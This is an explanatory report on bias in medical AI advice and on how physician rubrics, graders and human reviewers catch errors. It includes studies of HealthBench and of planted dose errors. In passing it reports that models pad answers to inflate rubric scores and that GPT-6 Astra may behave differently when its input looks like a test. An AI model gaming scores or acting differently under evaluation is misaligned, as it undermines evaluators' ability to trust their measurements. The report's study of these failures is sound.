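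Most research on whose views majority labels leave out concerns offensive or unsafe text, not medicine. *The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review, concludes that such labels typically default to a Western, white and male perspective. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) found that most demographic groups judged some texts unsafe that the majority had labelled safe. However, the mix of raters does not always matter. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters, ten per scenario, chose the better of two actions in everyday situations, and their preferences for particular traits were consistent across demographic groups.

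### Physicians, equity experts and the public rate the same model

The most detailed medical evidence comes from Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024), in *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*. They built EquityMedQA, seven sets of questions meant to provoke biased answers, with 4,619 examples in all. Some questions contain a prejudiced premise. Others come in pairs that differ only in the patient's identity or location. Google's medical model Med-PaLM 2 answered them, and the researchers collected 17,099 ratings from 11 physicians, nine health-equity experts and 262 members of the American public. Five of the equity experts also had medical training.

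Raters checked each answer for six kinds of bias: whether it was inaccurate for some groups, left a group out, used stereotypes, ignored social causes of ill health, accepted a biased premise, or risked withholding care or information from some people. On a mixed set of 240 questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8% of ratings and equity experts in 22.0%. When the researchers took the majority verdict within each group, the public reported more bias than either. Among the public, younger people reported more bias than older people, and Black participants more than white ones, while men and women did not differ significantly.

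Across the EquityMedQA sets, physicians and equity experts reported bias at similar rates, 14.1% and 12.6%. But equity experts reported more inaccuracy and exclusion in answers about American health disparities, and physicians reported more bias in answers to ordinary health searches.

The comparisons between answers matter more for training, because a reward model learns from choices like these. Raters compared Med-PaLM 2's answers to ordinary health questions with its predecessor's and chose the less biased one. Physicians saw a difference in only 4% of pairs, compared with 21% for equity experts. A reward model trained on the physicians' choices would therefore have about a fifth as many pairs from which to learn about bias.

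In a smaller check, five physicians and five equity experts rated answers to nine questions about known racial myths in medicine. Med-PaLM 2 repeated a false claim about differences in skin thickness between Black and white patients, and only one rater in each group flagged it. Most raters also did not flag answers that recommended older formulas for kidney function, which adjust for race, over newer ones that don't. The older formulas estimate higher kidney function for a Black patient from the same blood test result, so a doctor could prescribe nitrofurantoin to someone whose kidneys are too weak for it.

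A majority vote in either group would have approved both answers. Physicians spent a median of about a minute on each item, and Pfohl and colleagues suggest fatigue as one reason for the misses. The researchers also had no independent standard of truth, so a group that reported more bias was not necessarily better at detecting it. Members of the public, for instance, may have flagged answers out of caution when they lacked the expertise to judge them.

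### Changing one label in a patient's record

Med-PaLM 2 dates from 2023, and researchers have since tested many newer models without raters, by giving a model the same case repeatedly and changing only the patient's social description. *Implicit Bias in Large Language Model Diagnosis of Eating Disorders* explains that if the answers differ systematically, the description caused the difference, though the test cannot show why the model responded to it.

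Mahmud Omar and colleagues published the best-known study of this kind in *Nature Medicine* in April 2025. They gave nine models 32 versions of each of 1,000 emergency cases, which TechTarget describes as half real and half synthetic, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, all nine models recommended urgent care, invasive procedures or mental-health assessment more often for patients labelled Black, homeless or LGBTQIA+. The models recommended advanced scans more often for patients with high incomes.

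In *New Model, Old Risks?* (Omar, Agbareia and colleagues, 2025), the group then tested OpenAI's GPT-5 on 500 physician-validated emergency cases, running each with 32 different labels and once with none. GPT-5 did no better than its predecessor, GPT-4o, and seemed worse on several measures. It assigned higher urgency but less advanced testing to several marginalised groups. With several LGBTQIA+ labels, it recommended mental-health screening in 100% of cases, compared with 41% to 73% for comparable groups with GPT-4o. There is no clinical justification for screening all these patients regardless of why they came to hospital.

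A tool built on medical literature showed a narrower version of the problem. *Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* tested OpenEvidence, the service in the Harvard usage study, on 100 cases with 20 sociodemographic labels. The tool's advice on triage, tests and treatment stayed consistent across labels, but it recommended mental-health screening for 78% to 87% of patients labelled homeless, compared with 9% of those without a label. The model seems to have followed published guidance where that was detailed and relied on its own associations elsewhere.

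A patient's identity sometimes bears on good care, so answers that differ by identity are not always biased. *Evaluating anti-LGBTQIA+ medical bias in large language models* therefore sorted its questions by whether identity should affect the answer. An automated check that ignores this distinction can penalise sound medical reasoning. In *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support*, Gemini 2.5 Pro lost marks for citing a patient's African descent in support of a kidney diagnosis, although the reasoning was clinically appropriate. Nearly every model in that study had a perfect bias score, but the researchers had not designed the questions to provoke bias.

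Sex and age pose the same difficulty. In *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, Wong (2026) gave three newer models the same symptoms of persistent headache, morning nausea, blurred vision and other visual disturbances. Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended the emergency room for 96.7% of young men and 6.7% of women of the same age. The figures were 66.7% and 6.7% for GPT-5.4-mini, and 23.3% and 0% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The gap disappeared at age 65. For young women, the models settled on a disorder of raised pressure in the skull, which does mostly affect women of childbearing age. For young men, they kept a tumour or similar growth among the possible diagnoses. But the models rated the symptoms as comparably severe in both sexes, and a tumour needs to be ruled out quickly even when it is less likely.

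Combining models does not cancel such effects. In *Disparity Laundering* (2026), Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang built 20 teams from five open models and four ways of organising their discussion. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports that the teams triaged Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical patients in 57 of 60 runs and showed no difference in the other three.

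Human triage has tended to err the other way. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a finding that Black men were 41% more likely than white women to receive too low a priority. The models were evidently not just copying triage nurses. They may have picked up warnings about undertreatment from their training text, or from raters anxious to avoid it. *Disparity Laundering* rejects the idea that error in either direction is a benefit. Emergency capacity is limited, and needless escalation exposes patients to unnecessary procedures. The models' error might offset human bias, but nobody has calibrated it to match.

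Most of these studies could not determine which of two different answers was right. Philip Jarrett and colleagues could, because they used records of what later happened to patients. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) describes how they paired emergency patients who looked similarly ill on arrival and asked three open models which was more likely to deteriorate and should get priority. They then added details to the records. *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first* (Alexander, 2026) gives the results of 221,556 comparisons. When the patient who later deteriorated was described as a frequent visitor, a model switched its choice to the other patient in up to 9.4% of comparisons. Adding a history of psychiatric emergencies had the same effect in up to 9.5%.

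Race, language and insurance caused no consistent harmful shift in that test, but stigmatising phrases caused 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points more harmful shift than neutral descriptions of the same idea. A clinician's prejudice can therefore reach the model through the patient's notes after training has ended, and feedback from other clinicians during training would have to teach the model to discount it.

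### Evidence that bias can fall

Newer models have improved on some measures. *Generative pre-trained transformer reinforces historical gender bias in diagnosing women's cardiovascular symptoms* asked two OpenAI models to invent patients with 15 conditions. GPT-4 produced too many men for 93% of the conditions, by 30% on average. GPT-4o did so for 73%, by 19%, but produced too many women for the rest. HospiMedica's *Study Reveals Persistent Race and Gender Bias in Medical AI Models* reports that o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, later models built to reason at length, still reproduced racial and gender stereotypes across 36,000 invented cases.

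According to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025), OpenAI's researchers also reported that GPT-5 showed 30% less political bias than the company's earlier models. Omar and colleagues found the same model no fairer to patients than GPT-4o. These results are compatible because political slant and unequal treatment of patients are different biases, and reducing the one a company measures can leave others unchanged.

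Models can also be less biased than the professionals they advise. *Comparing Generative Artificial Intelligence and Mental Health Professionals for Clinical Decision-Making* tested whether a history of trauma distracts from a patient's actual disorder. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude chose the right diagnosis and treatment every time. In a case of obsessive-compulsive disorder after physical trauma, the models gave the correct diagnosis an average rating of 6.91, compared with 5.75 from the professionals. Llama, the fourth model, often chose post-traumatic stress disorder instead when the trauma was sexual. The experiment did not test whether professionals improve when they consult a model.

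Training for a specific task may also reduce bias. In 2024 *Large language models to identify social determinants of health* added race or gender to sentences from which models had to extract facts about patients' social circumstances. Models fine-tuned for the task changed their answers in 14.3% of cases, compared with 21.5% for ChatGPT. But the underlying models also differed, so the training may not explain the gap.

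General safety training looks less effective. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* examined ten models and, in a supplementary test, changed the demographic labels on real, anonymised case reports. ChatGPT-4o's recommendations showed a bias rate of 90%. Training a model not to write offensive sentences evidently doesn't always change how it chooses between patients.

None of these studies measures a model's bias before and after expert feedback while varying which experts give the feedback. That experiment would show how much bias the experts remove and how much they add.

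### What to do when raters disagree

Majority voting takes little effort and filters out careless mistakes, but it also discards well-founded objections. This loss is greatest when few of the raters are among the people at risk. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) cites an argument that the majority may be systematically wrong in such cases, and warns that training on human preferences faces a similar problem.

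A developer can instead build separate models of different raters' judgements. *Beyond Majority Voting* groups raters by how often they agree with one another, which avoids assuming that people of the same ethnicity or age think alike. Yet *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found that models of individual raters predict people with popular opinions better, and that more labels from a person did not significantly improve the predictions. The models are therefore less accurate for people with less popular opinions, whom they are supposed to protect. Separate models can also give different answers, so somebody has to decide whose model will advise the doctor.

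*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* proposes a compromise that adds underrepresented groups' rules to a model of the majority's judgements. The added rules can only make the combined model classify more texts as unsafe. This suits an abuse filter better than a medical adviser, because an overcautious adviser may withhold information from patients.

Reporting the spread of ratings would have preserved the lone objections to the skin-thickness myth, and a hospital choosing a model could then investigate them. But training requires a score, and acting on every objection produces many false alarms. If five raters each independently flag 5% of good answers by mistake, a good answer has a 22.6% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of being flagged by at least one of them. An expert would have to find time to review each flagged answer.

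The remaining option is to choose raters from the people whom bad advice would harm, so that homeless patients, for example, have a large say on advice about homeless patients. They are likely to notice insults and false assumptions that physicians accept. But they have less technical knowledge, since few patients can tell that a kidney formula is out of date, and raters from small groups are harder to recruit. Someone must also decide whose harm counts most, a question of values that some developers have begun to put to the public. For errors of fact, such as the skin-thickness myth, a rater who knows the evidence is more useful than a representative panel.

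## Can expert evaluation find the errors that remain?

Expert-written tests catch many of the errors the experts anticipated but miss most others. When researchers planted clinically serious mistakes in a model's answers, the altered answers usually scored the same as the originals on physicians' rubrics.

### How physicians' criteria become a score

HealthBench, the source of many of the training results described earlier, is the best-known test of this kind. OpenAI released it in May 2025 after working with 262 physicians in 60 countries, who wrote criteria for judging replies to 5,000 health conversations. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which compares it with a Chinese test, reports that HealthBench has 48,562 criteria, with a median of 11 per conversation, and that language models generated most of the conversations.

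A physician writing a criterion describes something a reply might do and gives it a weight between −10 and 10. *HealthBench*, a guide from Inspect Evals, the UK AI Security Institute's library of tests, gives the example of a woman who needs insulin but fears needles. A reply earns 7 points for explaining how to monitor her safety and 6 for addressing her fear. It loses 8 for inventing clinical information and 2 for being too technical. Most criteria apply to a single conversation. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that another 34 are shared across conversations, and that physicians attached one to a conversation if at least two-thirds of them agreed it was relevant.

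A language model, GPT-4.1, does the grading. It reads the conversation and one criterion at a time, and answers "met" or "not met". Its instructions, which *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) reproduces, generally require a reply to satisfy every part of a criterion. The score for the conversation is:

points from all the criteria met / total of the positive points available

A reply that meets enough negative criteria scores below zero. OpenAI averages the scores across all conversations and reports a negative average as zero.

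OpenAI compared its grader, GPT-4.1, with physicians. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark* reports that the grader agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with one another. The file behind this check holds 60,896 physician grades, but *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) notes that they all concern the 34 shared criteria, which make up only about 14% of the criteria in use.

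The choice of grader also changes the scores. When Inspect Evals used a cheaper grader on 250 conversations, OpenAI's o3 scored 0.505 instead of the 0.60 OpenAI reported. On the hardest conversations, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 0.205 instead of 0.02. The smaller sample explains some of the difference, but scores from different graders are not interchangeable.

### How physicians and current models score

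In 2025, physicians who answered HealthBench questions without AI scored 0.13. Those who could start from the answers of OpenAI's September 2024 models scored 0.31. With the April 2025 models' answers, physicians scored 0.48 and the models alone scored 0.49, so the physicians' editing no longer produced a measurable improvement. The 0.13 is weak evidence of how well these physicians treat patients, because completeness accounts for 39% of the criteria and a doctor's brief reply earns few of those points even if everything in it is right.

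HealthBench has since become less useful for comparing leading models. *InclusionMed* (2026), an open project that compares medical AI systems, ran eight models on it and dropped it because their scores differed too little. The project instead uses HealthBench Professional, which OpenAI released in April 2026. That test has 525 tasks from 190 physicians, covering consultations, documentation and medical research. The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reports that about a third of the tasks came from doctors looking for the models' weaknesses, and that OpenAI over-represented the hardest conversations by a factor of 3.5.

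The new test also charges for length, which limits the padding that inflated rubric scores in training. *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives the formula:

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (number of characters − 2,000)

On a scale of 0 to 100, every extra 1,000 characters costs 2.94 points. A reply of 4,400 characters therefore loses about 7 points.

At the launch, physicians with unlimited time and internet access scored 43.7. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 scored 48.1 on its own and 59.0 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0. Newer models score about as high as ChatGPT for Clinicians did, without the clinical product. The developers of the medical model KMed-31B report 59.1 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 57.8 for Claude Opus 5 and 43.1 for their own model. Developers can also make mistakes when they run these tests. OpenAI published the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026)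 on 3 September and corrected its HealthBench figures on 22 September because it had misconfigured the evaluation.

*InclusionMed* reports HealthBench Professional scores for the ten models that ranked highest in its overall index. The median score was 69.1 for communicating with patients, 55.5 for clinical decisions and 47.0 for medical calculation. GPT-6 Astra scored 82.0 for communication and 56.3 for calculation. All ten did worse at planning treatment than at assessment and diagnosis. The models are thus weakest at the kind of work that produces doses, and a rubric can easily miss a wrong dose.

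### A hundredfold overdose with the same score

Suppose physicians write this rubric for the doctor's question about a urinary infection:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Recommends a suitable first-choice antibiotic | +7 |
| Asks about kidney function | +5 |
| Lists the warning signs that should bring the patient back | +5 |
| Recommends a urine test | +3 |
| Tells the patient to wait without treatment | −6 |

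The positive points add up to 20. One reply recommends nitrofurantoin at 100 milligrams twice a day for five days, lists the warning signs and suggests a urine test, but doesn't ask about the kidneys. It scores (7 + 5 + 3) / 20, or 0.75. A second reply is identical except that the dose is 10,000 milligrams. It still names the antibiotic, lists the signs and suggests the test, so it also scores 0.75.

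With an added 8-point criterion for "gives 100 milligrams twice a day for five days", the safe reply would score 23 / 28, or 0.82, and the reply with the overdose 15 / 28, or 0.54. But the new criterion checks only the dosage. If the reply also gave the temperature at which a fever needs urgent care, the physicians would need another criterion for that. A general penalty for "inaccurate information" would cover every number, but the grader would have to recognize the wrong dose without being given the right one.

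### Thirteen kinds of planted error

Farrow and colleagues at Oxford measured how often this happens. They had o3 answer 500 HealthBench questions, and then used other models to add one error at a time while leaving the rest of each answer almost untouched. They defined 13 types of error with the help of clinicians:

- **Facts:** a wrong dose, a wrong threshold for acting, a wrong treatment, or invented evidence.
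- **The patient's situation:** a missed reason not to give a drug, a wrong diagnosis, or an unsupported additional diagnosis.
- **Urgency:** too little or too much.
- **Omissions:** a missing step, or a failure to ask for information.
- **Certainty:** overconfidence, or a conclusion stretched to people it doesn't fit.

Two models had to agree that a type of error could apply to an answer before a third inserted one. A program then checked that the edit was small, and another model checked that the error was present and could matter. To test whether these errors were clinically serious, the researchers showed 117 pairs of answers to 12 reviewers, with two of them reviewing each pair. The reviewers were five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist. In 80.3% of the 234 reviews, the reviewer judged that the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management.

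The two reviewers agreed on 69.2% of the pairs. Most disagreements concerned errors that changed how convincing or urgent an answer sounded. For example, one model cited an invented study for a true statistic about hair transplants. A physiotherapist thought this would not change the patient's care, while a doctor thought it might persuade the patient to accept the operation.

The researchers then scored both versions with each test's own rubric and grader. They measured discrimination as the share of pairs in which the original scored higher, plus half the share of ties. A perfect test would score 1, and tossing a coin would score 0.5.

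| Test | Original scored higher | Tie | Answer with the error scored higher | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 |
| LiveMedBench | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 |
| HealthBench Professional | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 |

HealthBench Professional separates current models better than HealthBench does, but it was the least sensitive to planted errors. A model that added one such error to every answer would lose points on about 7% of the tasks and gain points on nearly 4%. The main reason is probably that HealthBench Professional's rubrics are short, averaging 2.16 criteria per task, compared with 11.45 on HealthBench.

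The study is limited because the errors were artificial and nobody had checked that the original answers were correct. GPT-4.1, the grader for HealthBench, is also an old model. But when the researchers graded a similar set of HealthBench answers with two newer models, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM 5.2, ties were still the most common result.

### Why a fixed list misses the most dangerous numbers

A physician writing a rubric can foresee that chest pain needs urgent care, and will usually include a criterion for it, but can't predict which of the many numbers in a reply will be wrong. Farrow and colleagues had three models check whether any question-specific criterion covered the altered content. The next table compares the result with the reviewers' judgements and the HealthBench scores for seven of the 13 types.

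| Error | Reviews judging that it could change care | Original scored higher | No specific criterion on the altered content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little urgency | 100% | 72.8% | 24% |
| Wrong treatment | 94.4% | 60.5% | 45% |
| Missed reason not to give a drug | 94.4% | 56.7% | 47% |
| Missing step | 94.4% | 33.6% | 35% |
| Wrong dose | 100% | 19.9% | 72% |
| Wrong threshold | 100% | 15.8% | 88% |
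| Invented evidence | 50.0% | 18.8% | 95% |

The reviewers' percentages are based on only 18 reviews for each type of error. But the reviewers all agreed that wrong doses and wrong thresholds could change care, and the rubrics rarely penalised either type of error.

Missing criteria, which Farrow and colleagues conclude are the main obstacle, seem to be only part of the problem. In their data, even the criteria that concerned the altered content had a discrimination of just 0.609. For a wrong dose, the researchers counted a criterion as relevant if it referred to the drug. "Recommends nitrofurantoin" would therefore count as relevant, even though an answer recommending 10,000 milligrams of the drug would satisfy it.

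Longer rubrics did not solve the problem either. They broke some ties, but often in favour of the answer with the error. Stating the facts in the rubric helped. In a separate experiment on 490 pairs of right and wrong answers, removing the criteria that checked specific medical facts reduced discrimination on the hardest pairs from 0.792 to 0.662 and increased ties from 3.6% to 39%.

The researchers also told the grader what to look for by adding a penalty for each of the 13 error types. It then caught 86.4% of the answers with too much urgency and 61.8% of the wrong treatments, but only 30.8% of the wrong doses and 16.7% of the wrong thresholds. It seemed to do best on invented evidence, where it caught 90.6%. But when the researchers replaced the invented studies in 30 answers with real ones published after 2024, the grader labeled 29 of them fabricated. In one case, its stated reason was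 that a study dated 2026 could not exist because 2026 was in the future. It also labeled eight of ten real studies from before 2024 fabricated, so the problem was not limited to recent studies. Because the grader labeled most real citations fabricated too, its high catch rate on invented evidence does not help anyone decide which citations to trust.

These results also bear on rubrics used as a training reward, since training cannot discourage an error that costs no points.

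### Checking claims against sources

A grader can look facts up instead of relying on a physician to list them or on its own memory. Farrow and colleagues tried this on 380 pairs of answers that the HealthBench rubric had scored equally. GPT-4.1 split each answer into about 32 claims, searched Google for each one, and judged whether the results supported it. The claims it extracted included the planted error in 88.7% of the answers, and it judged the error unsupported in 87.5% of those. Overall, it caught about 78% of the errors the rubric scores had missed, including most of the wrong doses.

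But it also flagged claims in 55.3% of the original answers. Nobody verified those claims, so some may have been errors by o3 and others may have been true statements for which a general web search found no clear support. Flags on true statements would add to reviewers' work. Suppose 50 of every 1,000 answers contain a dangerous error, and the checker flags 78% of those and 55.3% of the sound ones. A doctor would have to review about 564 answers to find 39 errors, and about 14 of every 15 flags would be false.

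Better sources, such as the clinical guidelines that Baichuan's checker searched, should reduce the false alarms. But thorough checking is expensive. Farrow and colleagues tried the medical checker MedScore but abandoned it because it produced about 170 claims per answer, and verifying them all would have exceeded their budget.

This kind of fact-checker cannot find omissions, because a missing warning leaves no claim to look up, so the researchers excluded omissions from this experiment. Yet omissions caused most of the severe errors in Wu and colleagues' safety test. Rubrics and fact-checks therefore complement each other, because a rubric can require a warning that the reply left out, and a search can find a wrong number that no physician thought to include in the rubric.

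### What it means to match one expert

In many medical tasks, a model's output can be checked against the text it was given. A summary of a consultation, for example, should add nothing that the doctor and patient didn't say and leave out nothing important. Aali, Bikia and colleagues (2025) trained models to make this comparison using a method called MedVAL, described in *Toward expert-level medical text validation with language models*.

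Physicians defined four levels of risk, from text that needs no expert review to text that an expert must rewrite. Their assessments did not enter the training, which relied on two language models. One model wrote a clean version of a text and a second version with a chosen amount of damage, d, set at 0, 0.33, 0.67 or 1. The other model estimated the damage in each version without being told d. If a is its estimate for the clean version and b its estimate for the damaged one, the training example receives this score:

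1 − [a² + (b − d)² + (b − a − d)²] / 6

Correct estimates give a score of 1. If d is 0.67 and the second model detects no damage in either version, the score is still 0.85, so the cut-off for keeping an example has to be strict. Aali and colleagues kept the high-scoring examples and trained new checkers on them. This method doesn't need physicians' labels, but it tends to drop examples whose errors the second model couldn't detect, so the new checkers get little training in finding such errors.

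To test the checkers, 12 physicians assessed 840 texts that models had written for six tasks, including summaries of radiology reports and Spanish translations of hospital notes. Aali and colleagues compared the verdicts of ten language models with the physicians' using F1, which combines the share of flagged texts that were unsafe with the share of unsafe texts that the model flagged. MedVAL training raised the average F1 for sorting safe from unsafe text from 66.2% to 82.8%. The average F1 for choosing among the four levels of risk rose only from 36.7% to 51.0%. Risk levels matter because a hospital short of reviewers needs to know which texts to read first.

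On a subset that several physicians had assessed, the researchers found performance "statistically non-inferior to a single human expert", meaning that a statistical test ruled out the model being worse by more than a chosen margin. This is a modest standard because single experts often disagree, as Farrow and colleagues' reviewers did on nearly a third of the pairs. If each expert were right 80% of the time and their mistakes were independent, a majority of three would be right about 90% of the time, so a model that matched one expert would be less accurate than the panel. The model could also miss the same errors that experts miss. For example, a checker that behaved like a typical physician in Pfohl and colleagues' study would have approved the false claim about skin thickness.

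MedVAL judges a text mainly by whether it agrees with its source. If the hospital record contains a wrong diagnosis, a summary that repeats the error passes. One of the six tasks, answering patients' questions about medicines, has no source beyond the question. The checker must then rely on its existing knowledge, much as a grader must when a rubric penalizes "inaccurate information".

### Tests closer to clinical work

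An assistant connected to patients' records can make mistakes that don't appear in a written answer, such as ordering the wrong test or saving a note that doesn't match the order. PhysicianBench, one of the tests in *InclusionMed*, gives models 100 cases in a simulated record system, where they have to look up information, place orders and document their work. Programs check the state of the record and a rubric covers the reasoning, with 670 checkpoints in all. A model passes a case only if it passes every checkpoint in it.

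Ten leading models together failed 912 checkpoints, or about 14% of the total. If failures were spread evenly and independently over the cases, a model with that failure rate would complete about 38% of the cases without a mistake. Clinical reasoning accounted for just over half of the failures, partly because more checkpoints tested it than anything else. The median failure rate was highest for carrying out actions, at 17.4%, followed by documentation at 14.6%. A test that graded only written advice would have missed many of these failures.

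A model may also behave differently when its input looks like a test, and OpenAI lists this test awareness as one limitation of its alignment results for GPT-6 Astra.

Trying a tool in ordinary practice avoids some of these problems. Before OpenAI launched ChatGPT for Clinicians, doctors tested it in 6,924 conversations during their everyday work. According to The Decoder, they rated 99.6% of the responses safe and accurate, which leaves about 28 that they did not, if each conversation counts once. The 99.6% figure comes from OpenAI, which sells the product, and it accounts only for errors the doctors noticed, so a response with a wrong threshold counted as safe if the doctor accepted it.

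## Do professionals notice when the advice is wrong?

Professionals notice some wrong advice but miss a lot of it. In recent studies, they caught anywhere from about one in six errors to four in five. Whether that is good enough depends on how often the advice is right, because reviewers can also overrule good advice.

### How good a reviewer has to be

Suppose a model's advice is right with probability q. A reviewer corrects a share c of the wrong advice and overturns a share f of the right advice. The accuracy of the final decisions is then:

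q(1 − f) + (1 − q)c

The term q(1 − f) is the share of cases in which the advice is right and survives review, and (1 − q)c is the share in which the advice is wrong and the reviewer corrects it. Reviewers must fix an error, not just notice it, for it to count towards c. For example, c does not include a case where a doctor rejects nitrofurantoin for a patient with failing kidneys but then picks another unsuitable drug.

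Review raises accuracy only if the reviewer corrects more advice than they spoil, which means that:

c / f > q / (1 − q)

Take a doctor who corrects 40% of wrong advice and overturns 5% of right advice, so that c/f is 8.

| Advice that is right before review | c/f needed for review to help | Accuracy after this doctor's review |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 67.5% |
| 70% | 2.3 | 78.5% |
| 90% | 9 | 89.5% |
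| 98% | 49 | 93.9% |

The doctor's review raises a mediocre adviser's accuracy by 8.5 percentage points but lowers a good one's by half a point and an excellent one's by about four. A better model leaves fewer errors to correct and more right advice to wrongly overturn, so its reviewer must be more discerning. If the advice is right 98% of the time and the doctor corrects 40% of the errors, the review helps only if the doctor overturns less than 0.8% of the right advice.

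The formula weights all errors equally, but some may matter more to patients than others. If the errors the doctor corrects would do twice as much harm as the ones the doctor introduces, review still reduces total harm at 90%, even though it slightly lowers accuracy.

Automation bias makes professionals less likely to catch wrong advice (c), but also less likely to override good advice (f). If a doctor accepts all of the model's advice, the review changes nothing and the final accuracy is the model's. That is harmless while the model is more accurate than the doctor, but it offers no protection when the model is wrong.

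### People and models together

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. In more than 95% of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the model's output. The study measured differences in performance with Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by the standard deviation of the scores. On average, the combinations did better than people working alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

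People and the model together did better than either alone when people were the stronger of the two (g = 0.46), but worse than the model alone when the model was stronger (g = −0.54).

In one team's experiments, cited by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with a model's help did worse than the model alone on one task and better on another. Both tasks used the same interface, the same pool of online workers and models that were right 73% of the time. People spotting fake hotel reviews were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with help, so in every 100 answers they spoiled four more than they corrected. People identifying birds were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. To get from 73% to 90%, they must have corrected at least 63% of the model's mistakes, and more if they spoiled any of its right answers.

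Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, reviewing AI medical advice will get harder as models improve. Physicians already scored below GPT-5.4 on HealthBench Professional when OpenAI released the test, although it measures the quality of written answers, not patient care.

Few of the systems in those experiments were generative. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find, screen and read the studies. It covers 1,955 results from 420 papers, nearly all of them new. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.35). Only 171 of the results allowed the second comparison. The studies also varied widely and measured speed and creativity as well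 as accuracy, and the researchers checked just 30 papers by hand at each stage. The finding that a model does better alone is also of limited use to a hospital that may not let it act alone.

*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026), by contrast, found that people working with OpenAI's GPT-4o outscored GPT-4o alone, and that they improved on their own scores even on questions the model could not solve by itself. GPT-4o raised people's performance by 24 percentage points on average, and the much weaker Llama-3.1-8B raised it by 16. The researchers attribute the gains to skill in drawing out information, checking for errors and judging how far to rely on the model. A doctor who uses a model this way helps produce the answer, which may give more chances to find a mistake than approving or rejecting finished advice.

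### Faulty suggestions in Lahore

The most direct test of automation bias in doctors using a language model is a randomised trial that Ihsan Ayyub Qazi led at Lahore University of Management Sciences between June and August 2025. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes the trial, in which 44 physicians in Pakistan worked through six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically.

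The physicians could consult GPT-4o's suggestions, conventional references, or both. Half received the suggestions unaltered. For the other half, the researchers inserted deliberate errors into the suggestions for three of the six cases. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, about 70% of participants in both groups consulted the model.

Three physicians graded the possible diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps, without knowing which group each participant was in. Participating physicians with unaltered suggestions averaged 84.9%, and those with faulty ones averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If the whole loss came from the three cases with planted errors, it averaged about 28 points per case.

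Scores for the leading diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%. These scores include partial credit, so they are not simply the share of diagnoses that were correct. According to the trial's registration on MedPath, a website that lists clinical trials, the best diagnosis earned 18 points, a reasonable alternative 9 and a wrong one 0.

The trial had no group working without AI, so the size of the bias is hard to judge. Physicians with unaltered suggestions had good advice on six cases, while the others had it on three. Even a physician who caught every planted error would probably have scored lower than the first group, having had less help. Part of the 14-point difference may come from losing good advice rather than from deferring to bad advice.

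Every participant in the trial had received 20 hours of AI literacy training, so the trial shows that the bias can persist after training, but not whether untrained doctors would have done worse. It therefore doesn't support the claim in *Can Physicians Still Verify AI?* (Ashoo, 2026) that the training made no difference to the bias.

### What doctors corrected in children's discharge summaries

*Doctors Miss AI Errors in Emergency Discharge Summaries* (Yesil, 2026) tested doctors in a children's emergency department on errors that a model made by itself. Researchers randomly assigned 153 children's discharge documents either to standard templates or to drafting by an open model running on the hospital's own computers. They analysed 117 cases, 58 of them with AI drafts that a doctor reviewed before signing.

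Doctors edited 48 of the 58 drafts. They removed 18 of the 22 unsupported statements the model had added (82%), but caught only 6 of the 22 abbreviations it had expanded wrongly (27%). In total, they caught 24 of the 44 errors, and the other 20 remained in documents that a doctor had approved.

A doctor who has just seen the child would probably notice an invented symptom more easily than a wrongly expanded abbreviation. The invented symptom conflicts with what the doctor remembers, while the wrong expansion replaces something that was in the notes and reads like a normal medical phrase. For example, "MS" can mean multiple sclerosis or mitral stenosis (a narrowed heart valve), and either would be plausible in a medical history.

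Assessors rated none of the discrepancies in the 117 final records for physicians as seriously consequential. This is reassuring, but with only 58 AI-assisted documents, a true serious-error rate of up to about 5% could have produced none. Families understood the AI-assisted documents about as well as the conventional ones. The trial took place at a single hospital and did not follow the children's long-term health.

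Yesil warns against using the number of edits as a measure of safety. A doctor can correct six wrong phrases in a draft and still miss a seventh, which then goes into the patient's record.

### Why professionals miss errors

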